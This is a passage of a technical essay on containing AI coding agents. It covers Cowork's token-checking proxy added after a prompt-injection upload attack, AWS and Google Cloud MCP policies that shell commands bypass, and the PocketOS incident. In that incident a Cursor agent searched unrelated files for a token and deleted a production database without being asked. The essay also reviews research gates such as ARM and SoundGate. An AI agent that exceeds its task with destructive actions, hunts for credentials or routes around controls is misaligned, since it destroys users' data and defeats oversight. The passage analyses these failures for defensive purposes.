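Approving only a single path, as Copilot's firewall allows, wouldn't have solved the problem, because two customers can upload files to the same API address and only the key determines whose account receives them. The operator could check the key or, if Cowork didn't need uploads, block them completely.

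Many other services accept uploads from anyone with an account. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist* warns that attackers can use commonly allowed domains to extract data, and advises operators to assess each domain before adding it. It also considers egress control one of the most consequential protections in a sandbox, because a successful prompt injection will probably fail to steal data if the agent can't send anything to a domain the attacker controls. The January attack doesn't fit this argument, because the attacker controlled only an account on the domain, not the domain itself.

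### A proxy that checks the token

Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a second check, in a proxy inside the VM that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy accepts a request only if it carries the token Cowork gave that VM for the session. It would reject the attacker's key, even though the key is valid and the destination is allowed. An upload with the session's own token would go to the user's account, where the attacker couldn't collect it.

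The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's service fetch data from another address. Otherwise, the service could contact addresses for the VM that the VM can't contact directly.

Anthropic put the check in the VM because, on its servers, an upload from Cowork with a valid key looks the same as one from any other program that uses the API. If the servers accepted only Cowork's session tokens, they would block ordinary customers. The proxy handles only one VM's traffic, so it can apply that rule without affecting anyone else.

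This is a good argument against relying on the service, but it doesn't show that the proxy has to be inside the VM. A proxy on the user's computer, just outside the VM, could presumably apply the same rule and would be harder for code in the VM to tamper with. An agent that gained full control of the VM might be able to disable a proxy inside it, but Anthropic says that two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms are enforced outside the VM's kernel and would survive such a takeover.

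Cloud sessions send all outgoing traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox. The sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass this proxy, so it is better protected against tampering. Anthropic mentions only a destination check in its description of the proxy, which leaves unclear whether the proxy also checks tokens.

The fix also covers only Anthropic's API. For other hosts, Anthropic documents an egress setting under which Cowork's tools can still reach any host allowed by name. If an administrator allows a file-sharing site, there is no check on whose account receives uploads there.

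Anthropic also concludes from the attack that custom software is often the weakest part of a system, because the hypervisor held while Anthropic's own proxy failed. But the proxy seems to have applied its rule correctly, so a well-tested commercial proxy with the same list of domains would have let the same upload through. The problem was the rule, and the repair required more custom software.

### Monitoring and startup failures

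Many companies use endpoint detection and response software to monitor programs on their computers for signs of an attack. The isolation that confined Cowork also prevented this software from inspecting what ran inside the VM, which appeared as a single process. Cloud sessions have the same drawback because they don't run on the company's computers.

Anthropic first gave administrators a way to export event logs, which it admits isn't the same as live monitoring. In June, Cowork's activity didn't appear in audit logs or in the Compliance API, Anthropic's interface for retrieving company records. The Compliance API now includes Cowork's activity for the standard product, but in the government version the API never records tool calls or conversations.

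In August, Constantin (2026) described another partial solution in *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data*. A feature called inference hooks lets a company's security tools inspect every prompt and tool call before Claude processes them. This could stop a confidential document from reaching the model, whereas a log would only record it afterward. But the hooks don't show the company what a program does inside the VM after a tool call starts it.

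If the VM can't start in a local session, Cowork's file and web tools now keep working, but shell commands return an error until the VM recovers. Under Claude Code's defaults, by contrast, shell commands run unconfined when the sandbox is broken.

### Files that remain after the session

When the agent changes a file in a mounted folder, the change goes directly to the user's disk and remains after the VM shuts down. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* and *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) both describe agents that wrote files inside a sandbox. Trusted programs outside the sandbox later acted on those files, with effects that the sandbox would have blocked. Neither result comes from Cowork, but Cowork also shares its workspace with programs outside the VM.

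Anthropic warns that hostile instructions saved in a workspace or in the agent's memory can affect the agent again each time it starts. Destroying the sandbox at the end of a cloud session doesn't remove instructions the agent has saved in a connected folder on the user's computer.

A read-only mount prevents sandboxed code from leaving such files in that folder. It suits tasks that only require reading, such as summarising a set of contracts. If the agent has to produce documents, the user can give it a separate output folder and check the contents before other programs use them.

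## AWS: service rules that recognise one route

When Cowork uploaded files with an attacker's key, Anthropic's servers couldn't distinguish the request from any other program's. AWS services can distinguish some agent requests, because the MCP servers that AWS runs mark every request they forward. A company can therefore block an agent from an action that a person with the same permissions may take. The rule doesn't cover commands the agent runs from its shell, because those requests aren't marked.

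### How a request gets its mark

AWS controls access through Identity and Access Management (IAM). A person or program usually acts in a role, an identity with a set of permissions, and policies on the role list what it may do. IAM refuses any operation that no policy allows, and a matching deny statement overrides every allow. According to its user guide, AWS gathers facts about each request, such as who sent it and which resource it concerns. Policy statements can depend on these facts, which AWS calls context keys.

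In late 2025 AWS released previews of four MCP servers that it hosts itself. The most general one, the AWS MCP Server, has a single tool that can carry out any of more than 15,000 AWS operations. The agent connects with the developer's existing permissions. According to AWS's March 2026 post on the subject, the server authenticates the request, adds two context keys and forwards it to the service that will perform the operation:

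- `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, the MCP mark, is true for a request through any AWS-managed MCP server.
- `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`, the server mark, contains the name of the particular server.

The service then checks the role's policies, which can refer to either mark. The tool wrapper supplies information about the route, and the target service decides whether to allow the request. This avoids the main weakness of the Postgres wrappers, which had to predict how the database would interpret a query.

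AWS used to have separate permissions for calling its MCP server, including one for read-only tools and one for tools that can write. AWS now warns that these permissions have no effect, even in deny statements. A company that had used them to block the server could therefore have lost its restriction without changing anything. The recommended replacement is a statement that denies every operation when the MCP mark is true. Its label in the March post, `DenyAllActionsViaMCP`, is too broad because the mark appears only on requests through servers that AWS hosts.

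### A ban on deleting files

Suppose a developer's role can read and delete files in S3, AWS's storage service. The company wants the developer to keep both permissions but doesn't want a coding agent to delete anything.

AWS's example policy has one statement that allows reading and listing, and another that denies deleting files and the buckets that hold them if the MCP mark is true. Neither statement grants permission to delete, so the developer's permission has to come from another policy on the role. The deny statement has an effect only if such a policy exists.

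Here is how S3 treats three attempts to delete the same file with this role:

| Request | MCP mark | Deny statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent calls the AWS-managed MCP server | True | Applies | Refused |
| The agent runs AWS's command-line program in its shell | None | Doesn't apply | File deleted |
| The developer runs the same program | None | Doesn't apply | File deleted |

The policy applies in the same way to the agent's shell command and the developer's, because both use the developer's role, request the same operation and lack the mark.

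AWS acknowledged this in a longer post on agent access in May 2026, writing that the agent has "two paths to the same AWS API" and that controls based on the marks "govern one path". AWS calls this a scope boundary and says the keys work as designed, which is fair. But in its March post, AWS had introduced the same deletion rule as a way to separate human-driven from AI-driven actions, without mentioning the shell. Someone who read only that post could easily have mistaken the rule for a limit on the agent.

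The mark identifies the server that forwarded a request, not who decided to make it. If an ordinary script called the managed server, its requests would get the mark too, even though no model was involved.

According to one sentence in AWS's user guide, the MCP mark is false on a direct call, but according to another, the mark is present only when a managed server makes the request. The deletion rule works the same either way, because neither a false mark nor a missing one matches "true". The difference would matter to a company that wrote the opposite rule, denying deletion when the mark is false, because that rule would never apply if direct calls have no mark. Writing it with `BoolIfExists`, a variant of the comparison that also matches when a key is missing, would work in either case.

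The policy also covers only the operations it names. If the role can write to S3, the agent could still replace a file's contents through the managed server.

### Two versions of a Kubernetes policy

Amazon EKS is AWS's service for running Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. AWS offers a dedicated MCP server for EKS, and AWS's example policy is meant to let agents use EKS through that server but not through the general AWS MCP Server.

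AWS published one version in March and another in May. Both allow all EKS operations if the server mark names the EKS server. They differ in when they deny those operations:

- **March:** the server mark is not the EKS server's name.
- **May:** the MCP mark is true, and the server mark is not the EKS server's name.

The two versions give the same results for requests through managed servers. A direct call has no server mark, so its result depends on how AWS handles missing keys. AWS treats an ordinary comparison with a missing key as false, but a negated comparison, such as "is not equal to", as true.

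Under the March policy, the missing server mark therefore counts as not matching the EKS server's name, so the deny statement blocks the call even if another policy gives the role full access to EKS.

Under the May policy, the deny statement applies only when both of its conditions hold. A direct call fails the test for a true MCP mark, so the deny statement doesn't apply. The allow statement doesn't apply either, because the call has no server mark to match. The call therefore succeeds if one of the role's other policies allows the operation. Otherwise, IAM denies it by default.

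| Request to EKS | March policy | May policy |
|---|---|---|
| Through the EKS MCP server | Allowed | Allowed |
| Through the AWS MCP Server | Denied | Denied |
| From the agent's shell | Denied | Depends on the role's other policies |
| From a person's command line | Denied | Depends on the role's other policies |

The March version covers the agent's shell, but it causes serious problems if people share the role. An engineer using the role couldn't inspect or repair a cluster from the command line, so during an outage they would have to work through an MCP client or find another role. Automated deployments that use the role would also fail because their requests don't have the server mark.

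Both versions of the statement have the label `DenyEKSOperationsViaOtherMCP`. This describes the May version accurately, but the March version also denies calls that use no MCP server. AWS may have made the change because of the effect on people, although the May post doesn't explain the change. The post still describes the policy as allowing EKS operations "only" through the EKS server, which is true only if no other policy gives the role access to EKS.

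The May version is better for a role that people and agents share. If only agents use the role, the March version blocks the role's direct route to EKS without taking access away from any people. It doesn't affect other roles, so it doesn't help if the agent's shell can use the developer's own credentials.

### Limits that apply on both routes

For direct calls, AWS recommends controls that don't depend on the marks. AWS describes several, and each sets a ceiling on what a request can do. An operation has to be under every ceiling, so the combined effect is an intersection:

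permitted = (*R* ∩ *B* ∩ *O* ∩ *S*) − *D*

*R* is the set of operations that the role's own policies allow. *B* is the set within its permission boundary, *O* the set within the organisation's limits, and *S* the set within the session policy. *D* contains whatever a deny statement blocks for this particular request. (The formula leaves out access that a resource's own policy grants, and a limit that the company doesn't use drops out.)

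For example, take these four sets:

- *R* = {read, write, delete}
- *B* = {list, read, write}
- *O* = {list, read, write, delete}
- *S* = {list, read}

Only reading is in all four sets. The boundary excludes deletion, and the session policy excludes writing. Listing is in three of the sets, but the role's own policies don't allow it, and the other limits can't grant it.

AWS's marks affect only *D*. *D* can include deletion for a request through the managed server, but may be empty for a shell command with the same credentials. If any of the other sets lacks deletion, the agent can't delete by either route.

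AWS advises companies to give agents narrow roles, assuming that an agent might use any permission it has and choosing permissions by how much damage would be acceptable. A developer's administrative role often has broad permissions because the company trusts the developer's judgement. An agent with the same role can make thousands of calls in seconds without that judgement.

With an off-the-shelf coding agent, the developer usually chooses the role in the MCP server's configuration. In AWS's examples, this setting applies to the MCP server or its local proxy, so it doesn't determine which credentials the agent's shell uses. A developer could give the server a restricted role while shell commands continue to use an administrator's profile. The company has to restrict both, perhaps by running the agent in a container that has only the agent's credentials.

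A security team can attach a **permission boundary** to a role to set the most it can do. If someone later gives the role a policy that is too generous, the boundary still applies. This works best on roles made for agents, because a boundary on a developer's ordinary role restricts the developer too.

**Organisation-wide policies.** A service control policy limits every user and role in the accounts it covers, so it still applies if a developer selects the wrong role. It affects only member accounts, not the organisation's management account. A resource control policy protects resources, including from callers outside the organisation.

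AWS's rule for blocking its managed MCP servers can cover every member account in an organisation, but it applies only to requests that carry the MCP mark, so it doesn't block requests an agent makes through the shell. To stop agents from deleting files by either route, the policy has to deny deletion whether or not a request carries the mark. People in those accounts then can't delete files either, unless the policy makes an exception for their roles.

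When a program assumes a role, AWS gives it temporary credentials, which the program can restrict further by attaching a session policy. In AWS's example, an agent assumes a data role with a standard read-only policy attached, so its credentials can only read, even if the role can also write. A custom agent can use a different session policy for each tool, so it doesn't need a separate role for each.

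A session policy applies to only one set of credentials, though, and the program that requested them usually has others. If the agent's shell can use those, it may be able to act without the session policy or assume the role again without it. Session policies therefore restrict both routes only if the restricted credentials are the only ones the shell can get. Developers also can't add session policies to an off-the-shelf coding agent's calls, because they don't control its code.

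### Removing the shell's credentials

AWS also suggests removing general-purpose tools from agents that can work entirely through MCP servers. This closes the direct route, as removing the shell did for the office agent, but most coding agents need a shell to build and test software.

Instead of removing an agent's shell, a developer may be able to remove the AWS credentials the shell can use. In July 2026 AWS added browser sign-in to the AWS MCP Server. Classmethod's *Trying Out the New "OAuth Authentication" Feature of the AWS MCP Server* confirmed that a coding agent could connect without a command-line profile or access keys on the machine. Previously, agents usually connected through a local proxy that used the developer's stored credentials.

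With browser sign-in, the agent program receives a token that lasts one hour. AWS encrypts the IAM credentials inside it and doesn't expose them to the program. Each token is also tied to the managed MCP server, so a shell command that found the token could presumably use it only through that server, which would add the marks. The sign-in gives the agent no extra permissions, so the role's ordinary limits still apply.

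This blocks the shell route only if the machine has no other AWS credentials, but many developers keep a command-line profile for their own work. A browser the agent controls is another possible route if the developer has signed in to AWS there.

### Marks from AWS and tags from other servers

Many companies run MCP servers themselves, including ones that AWS wrote and published. AWS doesn't automatically add its marks to requests from these servers. A company can change its server's code so that the server assumes a role and attaches a session tag, such as `AccessType` with the value `AI`. A policy can then deny deletion to any session with that tag.

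The policy is almost the same as the one for AWS's marks, but it gives weaker protection. AWS adds its marks inside its own service, where callers can't forge them. A self-managed server adds the tag itself, so AWS warns that the company has to trust that nobody has modified the server's code. By Anderson's standard, the tag is tamper-proof only if the agent can't change the server or its configuration, which is harder to ensure when the server runs on the developer's machine.

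A mistake can also remove the protection. If one copy of the server lacks the change, its requests arrive without the tag and the deny statement doesn't apply. A company can reduce this risk by giving the server a role that can't delete anything, even when the tag is missing.

Session tags have the advantage of staying with the temporary credentials for the whole session, whereas AWS's marks depend on each request going through a managed server. A shell command that used the self-managed server's temporary credentials would still have the tag, but one that used the developer's own credentials wouldn't.

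Administrators can also tag the role itself. AWS suggests a tag such as `Usage` with the value `Agent`, mainly so that security teams can find agent roles across many accounts. IAM policies can check role tags in the same way as session tags, so an organisation could deny deletion to every role with the agent tag. The denial would also cover shell commands that use the tagged role.

### Telling an agent's command from a person's

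The marks also appear in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, where the entry for a request through a managed server includes the server's name. AWS classifies these requests as data events, which a company has to choose to log. Once it does, a search for the server's name finds what agents did through that server, but not what they did from a shell. If a file disappears and the search finds no deletion, an agent may still have deleted it from a shell.

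In December 2026, AWS began to preview separate identities for agents. 林 (2026), in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*, reports that each running agent can receive its own short-lived credentials instead of sharing a role with other programs. One kind of credential lasts at most an hour. If an agent has only these credentials, its identity should appear on both MCP requests and shell commands, whereas the marks can't cover both. But KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* points out that an agent with a broad role can still do everything the role permits, even if it has a separate identity.

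The preview's built-in support covers EKS and AgentCore, AWS's hosting service for agents. A coding agent on a laptop is harder to handle because it normally shares the developer's credentials. Steele (2026) built a demonstration for this case on a Mac, described in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*. When a command needs AWS credentials, it gets them from a small helper program, which looks for environment variables that coding agents set when they start a tool. Claude Code and Codex, for instance, both store a session number in such a variable.

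The helper sends what it found to the company's identity provider, which includes the agent's name and session in the sign-in information for AWS. A feature introduced in macOS 27 lets the provider verify that the request came from an unaltered copy of the helper, so the agent can't simply replace the helper with one that always reports a human. AWS then records the agent and session in CloudTrail. According to Steele, IAM policies could also use this information to let a person open certain files but refuse the person's agent.

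This covers the shell, but detection depends on the agent leaving the usual signs. Steele calls it best-effort and says a malicious agent could hide those signs. It is meant to improve operations, not to lock anything down. The code is an AI-generated demonstration that Steele hasn't reviewed closely.

It could still catch a common failure, in which an agent turns to the shell only to finish its task, as in Li and colleagues' Gemini CLI runs. Such an agent has no reason to hide, so its commands would probably leave the usual signs. To guard against a hostile or misled agent, the company still needs to restrict the credentials themselves.

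### Google Cloud's two permissions

Google Cloud checks two permissions when an agent uses one of its MCP servers. According to Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management*, the caller needs `mcp.tools.call`, which allows it to call MCP tools in the project, and the ordinary permission for the underlying operation. For example, reading the description of a dataset in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, requires both `mcp.tools.call` and permission to view datasets. The call fails if either is missing.

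AWS dropped its separate permissions for MCP calls, so the ordinary permission and any rules about the marks on those calls determine whether a call is allowed. Google Cloud's extra permission makes it easy to turn off its MCP tools for a person or a project without changing anything else the person can do, but it can't give an agent access that the underlying permission doesn't provide.

An administrator can also make the tool-call permission depend on the service, the tool's name or the program making the call. One example policy blocks every program except an approved one. Another, in Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use*, denies calls to any tool that isn't labelled read-only, including tools with no label. A tool falsely labelled read-only would still be allowed.

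AWS's deletion rule names operations instead of tools. This suits the AWS MCP Server, whose one general tool can both read and delete, because a rule about tools would have to allow or block the whole tool. Google Cloud's approach works better with narrow tools, such as the one that only lists virtual machines.

The policy against tools that can write has documented gaps. It doesn't cover MCP servers from other providers, and Google Cloud's conditions can't control its own MCP server for Resource Manager, the service that organises projects and folders. The conditions apply only to `mcp.tools.call`, and an administrator can't combine them with other permissions in a deny policy.

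The policy therefore leaves direct calls untouched, although this is an inference and not a statement by Google Cloud. A shell command that contacts a Google Cloud service without using MCP doesn't need the tool-call permission. If the agent's account has permission to delete a dataset, a shell command should be able to delete it even though the policy blocks the MCP tool for doing so. A person who uses the same account directly can still delete it too. To stop the agent on both routes, an administrator has to give it a separate account without permission to delete the dataset, and keep the person's credentials out of its shell.

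## PocketOS: a stored token outside the agent's tools

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, using a credential that nobody had given it for the task. It was the agent built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It found the credential in a file and used it from the shell to send a request to Railway, which hosted the database. Railway offers its own tools for agents, but the request didn't go through any of them.

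### From a staging task to a lost database

Most of the details come from a post on X by the founder, Crane, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By this account, the agent was doing routine work in staging, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. It hit a credential mismatch and decided on its own to fix it by deleting a volume, which is Railway's term for the storage attached to a program such as a database.

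The agent needed an API token for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services, but it also permitted every other operation in Railway's API. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the production volume and its backups without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

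The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported for ABC News that Railway recovered the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, connecting with Crane. Both sides confirmed the recovery.

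Published dates for the incident conflict. Crane posted on Saturday 25 April that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, Friday 24 April. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also give 24 April. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is dated 27 April, when the press was covering the story.

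The OECD entry also describes a 30-hour outage, but Crane's 30 hours were the time between the deletion and the post. Railway still couldn't say at that point whether it could recover anything, and full recovery took about two days. Cooper had already replied to one of Crane's public messages by then, so the 30 minutes presumably began with their first direct conversation.

### What each place could have stopped

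At the agent interface, PocketOS relied on safety rules in its project configuration and in Cursor's system prompt, all of which were only instructions to the model. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a version-control program, unless the user asks for them. The deletion wasn't a git command, so even a program that strictly enforced this rule would have allowed the request.

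The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science cautions against treating such a "confession" as a sign of understanding, since a model produces it from patterns in its training data and the conversation. The agent's statement is therefore weak evidence of why it acted.

Blocking Railway's own tools in Cursor would not have stopped the request, because the agent sent it with a general-purpose program in the shell. A prompt before every shell command would have shown the request to a person. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor asked for approval or whether someone had turned approval off, which is the most important gap in the account. Even with a prompt, the approver would have had to realise that a volume identified only by a string of letters and digits held the production database.

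Railway had also built a tool wrapper, an MCP server that it was promoting the day before the deletion. Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, came out the following Tuesday and describes the server's limits. The server has a fixed set of tools, lets the user choose which projects it can reach, and uses short-lived tokens that aren't stored on disk. These limits are sensible, but Abdelwahab's conclusion that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" can only be true of calls that go through the server. Installing it would not have removed the old token from PocketOS's file.

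The operating environment could have stopped the agent at two points. The first was when the agent read the file containing the token. A sandbox could have hidden that file, but whoever lists the files to hide has to know which ones are dangerous, and Crane says PocketOS would never have stored this token if it had known what the token could do. It is safer to let the agent read only the directories it needs, provided none of them contains a token, or to keep credentials out of its environment altogether, as Cowork's virtual machine did with the user's login.

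The second point was the network, where an egress allowlist without Railway's API would have blocked the request even after the agent had found the token. But work on a staging system hosted at Railway may well require that API. Railway's *Public API* gives the same address for all environments, so an allowlist that included it would have let the deletion through.

Railway, the target service, already had narrower tokens. An account token can access everything its owner can, a workspace token can access one workspace, and a project token works in only one environment of one project. Crane's claim that tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource is therefore too strong, though it is right about operations.

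A project token for staging should have kept the agent away from production, but the domain token probably had to work in production, where customers use the addresses. A project token for production would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but nothing in Railway's description of these tokens suggests that it would have prevented the agent from deleting the production volume. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. The closest option was OAuth, which lets a user grant an outside app particular permissions, but Railway designed it for apps that people sign in to, not for a developer's own scripts.

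The other missing restriction was a delay on deletion. When someone deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, Railway kept it for 48 hours and let the user undo the deletion, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would almost certainly have saved the data. PocketOS might still have had an outage, but it could have reversed the deletion without waiting for Railway's engineers.

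Crane also called for confirmation before destructive operations. An agent could confirm by typing the volume's name, so Crane specified a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as one by text message. This would work, but it would also block automated scripts that delete volumes for good reasons, whereas a delay would let those scripts continue.

### A token works for whoever holds it

Railway's API checked that the token was valid and that its scope included the operation. It didn't check who had created the token, why, or which program was sending it. A token like this, which works for anyone who has it, is called a bearer token.

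An agent's official tool list is therefore a poor guide to what it can do. If the list includes a shell, the agent can also use any token its processes can read, at any service they can reach. Cursor's tool list would not have included deleting volumes at Railway. The agent got that ability from a token stored in a file, and would have lost it if Crane had revoked the token, even with Cursor's settings unchanged.

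A restriction on a person may not apply to a token that person holds. Railway's *Access groups* describes a feature that limits which projects each member of a workspace can open. A workspace token represents the workspace rather than a person, so it has no group and can reach every project. Railway advises customers to treat such a token as equivalent to an administrator's access. If an agent working for a junior developer found a workspace token on the developer's machine, it could reach every project, even if the developer had access to only one.

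To find out what an agent can do, an operator has to search its environment for credentials and look up the scope of each one. The operator can't infer that scope from a token's name or intended purpose. PocketOS thought of this one as a domain token, but nothing restricted it to domain operations.

The operator can then replace broad tokens, although Railway limits the choice. A pinned answer in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, from August 2026, says Railway has no read-only tokens. It recommends the MCP server and an instruction telling the agent to ask first, the kind of safeguard that had failed at PocketOS. Railway's documented token types also include nothing like AWS's session policies, which would let a program restrict a token before the agent got it.

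A developer may be able to get around this by using a token from a separate Railway account with the Viewer role. An account token can do only what its owner may do, and a Viewer can't change anything, so the token should come close to being read-only. The developer would still have to remove every other token from the agent's reach.

### The dispute over responsibility

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and told Leib, "I thought we were protected." PocketOS had paid for the most capable model it could get, written explicit safety rules and used a product whose maker advertised guardrails against destructive commands. Railway's page for creating tokens had no warning that a token for domains could delete a database. Crane's best argument is that customers can't guard against a power the provider hasn't disclosed.

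The argument is weaker for the backups. Crane complains that Railway stored them on the same volume as the data, but also quotes Railway's documentation, which states that wiping a volume deletes its backups. A company whose customers can't operate without its database should have kept a recent copy somewhere else.

Railway's best argument is that it did what an authenticated customer asked. Abdelwahab points out that deployment scripts depend on the API carrying out valid requests, and that the agent's request looked the same as a script's. Narrower tokens were available. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called a legacy endpoint that lacked the delay.

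The endpoint was less obscure than "legacy" suggests. In mid-April, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still told users to delete volumes this way and warned that deletion was permanent. Railway also knew that customers could delete volumes by mistake. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong production volume through the API. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". Abdelwahab concedes that the token page made the broadest scope the easiest choice.

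Neither Cursor nor Anthropic seems to have responded publicly at the time. ABC News had asked both for comment, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) had found no statement from either. The best defense of Cursor rests on its product's safeguards. Crane himself says that Cursor recommends human approval for privileged operations and has a planning mode meant to limit the agent to reading until the user approves. If PocketOS had allowed shell commands to run without approval, Cursor could reasonably argue that the customer had turned off the control that mattered. Cursor also did not control what Railway's token permitted.

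However, nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and searching unrelated files for a credential goes well beyond fixing a mismatch in staging. Crane also cites a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how the planning mode enforced its limits. Anthropic is in a similar position, since its model made the bad decision but Anthropic didn't choose the permissions under which Cursor ran it.

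Railway bears the most responsibility for making the mistake irreversible, because it had already built the delay and could have applied it to every customer's API calls at once. PocketOS could have limited the damage with its own backup. The agent decided to delete, and changes at Railway would not make Cursor less likely to try something similar at another provider.

### One repaired endpoint

Railway changed the API within days. On 1 May, it announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that volume deletions through the API now had the same 48-hour delay as those made through the dashboard. In sungkhum's support thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, Railway explained that it had updated the one API operation that lacked the delay. It also began delaying the deletion of a volume's backups.

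The delay can confuse Railway's users. In August, meirelon deleted a volume, saw it still listed and kept repeating the request, not realising that Railway had queued the deletion and emailed a link to cancel it (*Detached volumes can't be deleted*). An agent could easily make the same mistake, though in this case it would do little harm.

The repair covers the route that the agent took and leaves several others:

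| Way to lose the data | Does the 48-hour delay help? |
|---|---|
| Delete the volume in the dashboard | Yes, as before the incident |
| Delete the volume through the API | Yes, since the change |
| Wipe the volume without deleting it | No, and wiping also deletes its backups |
| Delete individual files on the volume | No; the volume itself remains |
| Delete tables through a database connection | No; the command goes to the database, not to Railway's API |

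Railway's *Backups* still had the warning about wiping in December 2026. In May, after the repair, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked in *Production Data Loss* for help with a replaced volume. The reply was that a deleted volume could be restored within 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" for a wiped one. Railway's *Using Volumes* describes how to delete individual files with the command-line program.

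On 22 May, a customer lost data through the database route. *Production Data Loss* (2026) reports that the customer accidentally ran a database migration command against production, which removed every table. The volume survived, but the database on it was empty. As with Supabase, a narrower API token wouldn't stop an agent that had the database password.

After the incident, Cooper promoted a product called Guardrails, but it doesn't cover deletion. In November, Railway's *Guardrails* listed three policies, which restrict public web addresses, public network proxies and the sources of deployed code. Railway had also promised to make token scopes clearer. Its December documentation explains them well and warns against sharing account tokens. However, Railway still limits its three types of token by resource, not by operation.

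Other Railway customers can't count on recovering their data as PocketOS did. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps offsite disaster backups for everyone, and that PocketOS's backups only looked unavailable after the deletion. But ten days before the incident, Railway's support bot told mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026), in *Volume accidentally overwritten*, that the only snapshots were the backups customers set up themselves. In July, denseflux (2026), in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, blamed Railway's built-in agent for a data loss. The bot replied that Railway couldn't restore data lost through users' actions, including actions its agent took for them.

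Railway's later guide to Postgres backups recommends adding copies that the customer makes and controls. These copies protect against an agent that finds a token only if they are stored where no token on the agent's machine can delete them.

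## Research systems that aim to check every route

The limits in Railway's MCP server could not have stopped the PocketOS agent, because the agent sent its request from the shell. Four research designs from 2026 are meant to put the check where an agent can't avoid it. ARM checks calls on their way to a tool server, SoundGate checks actions just before a tool carries them out, AgentBouncer checks requests to the operating system, and Kairos checks whatever leaves a virtual machine.

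### ARM: a proxy in front of the tool server

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes ARM (Agentic Reference Monitor), a proxy between an agent and its MCP server. ARM puts each tool call through four groups of checks, none of which uses a model, and blocks the call if it fails any group. The first group applies fixed limits, such as no access to private keys. The second examines where the data in the call came from. The third derives limits from the tool's schema, and the fourth applies the operator's own rules.

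The second group is the main novelty. ARM keeps a graph of calls and results, and gives each call the lowest trust level of any data it depends on. If an agent reads an untrusted email, passes the text through a formatting tool and tries to send the result, ARM still treats the outgoing message as untrusted. If the operator has labelled the fields of a result, ARM can also treat them differently, for example by trusting a contact's name but not the address.

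ARM also tracks refusals, because a refusal can reveal information. An agent denied permission to read a file can infer that the file exists and email that fact to an attacker, even though no data from the file has moved. ARM therefore links each refusal to the next tool call and blocks calls linked this way. Chinaei acknowledges that this can block harmless calls and miss delayed leaks. The published procedure may block even more calls. Read literally, it refuses any call that follows a refusal and records that as a new refusal, so it refuses the next call too.

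Chinaei claims complete mediation for ARM because it is the only proxy between the agent and the tool server. This covers calls to that server, but an agent with a built-in shell, a second MCP server or a stored token can act without going through the proxy. Chinaei later calls complete mediation "an operational assumption, not a property that code alone can guarantee". Moving the shell behind the proxy wouldn't be enough, because ARM would check the call that starts a program but not what the program does. ARM therefore suits agents whose tools are all narrow and all behind the proxy.

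Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-built attacks: the leak through a refusal, the reformatted email, and a contact record with one untrusted field. ARM blocked all three, and a version with a simpler check of the data's history blocked none. Checking a call took less than a millisecond. Chinaei designed each attack so that one of ARM's new features would decide the outcome, so the test shows that the features work but not how often they would stop a real attack. Chinaei didn't run a large benchmark with leading models or measure how many legitimate calls ARM would refuse.

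### SoundGate: a gate for approvals

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) begins with a flaw in agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. Many can run several branches of work at once. While one branch waits for a person's approval, another may issue a refund, and a rejection then comes too late to stop it. Khan reproduced this flaw in all five of the tested frameworks that can ask for approval in advance, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK.

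SoundGate is a separate program outside the framework. A short wrapper around each consequential tool submits the intended action to SoundGate and carries it out only after SoundGate releases it. Every action has the identity of its run and a key that stays the same if the framework repeats the step. SoundGate enforces four properties:

- P1, hold until decided: SoundGate doesn't release an action that needs approval until someone has made a decision.
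- P2, reject cancels: SoundGate never releases a rejected action, even if the agent submits it again.
- P3, no duplicates on replay: once SoundGate has released an action, it refuses any repeat with the same run and key.
- P4, fence on cancel: after someone cancels a run, SoundGate drops the run's held actions and refuses new ones.

P3 is necessary because some frameworks restart a step from the beginning after a pause, which could charge a customer twice. P4 deals with work that continues after a stop, as happened with Claude Code's stop tool in Li and colleagues' tests. SoundGate makes sure that a person's decision takes effect, but it doesn't check whether the action is a good idea.

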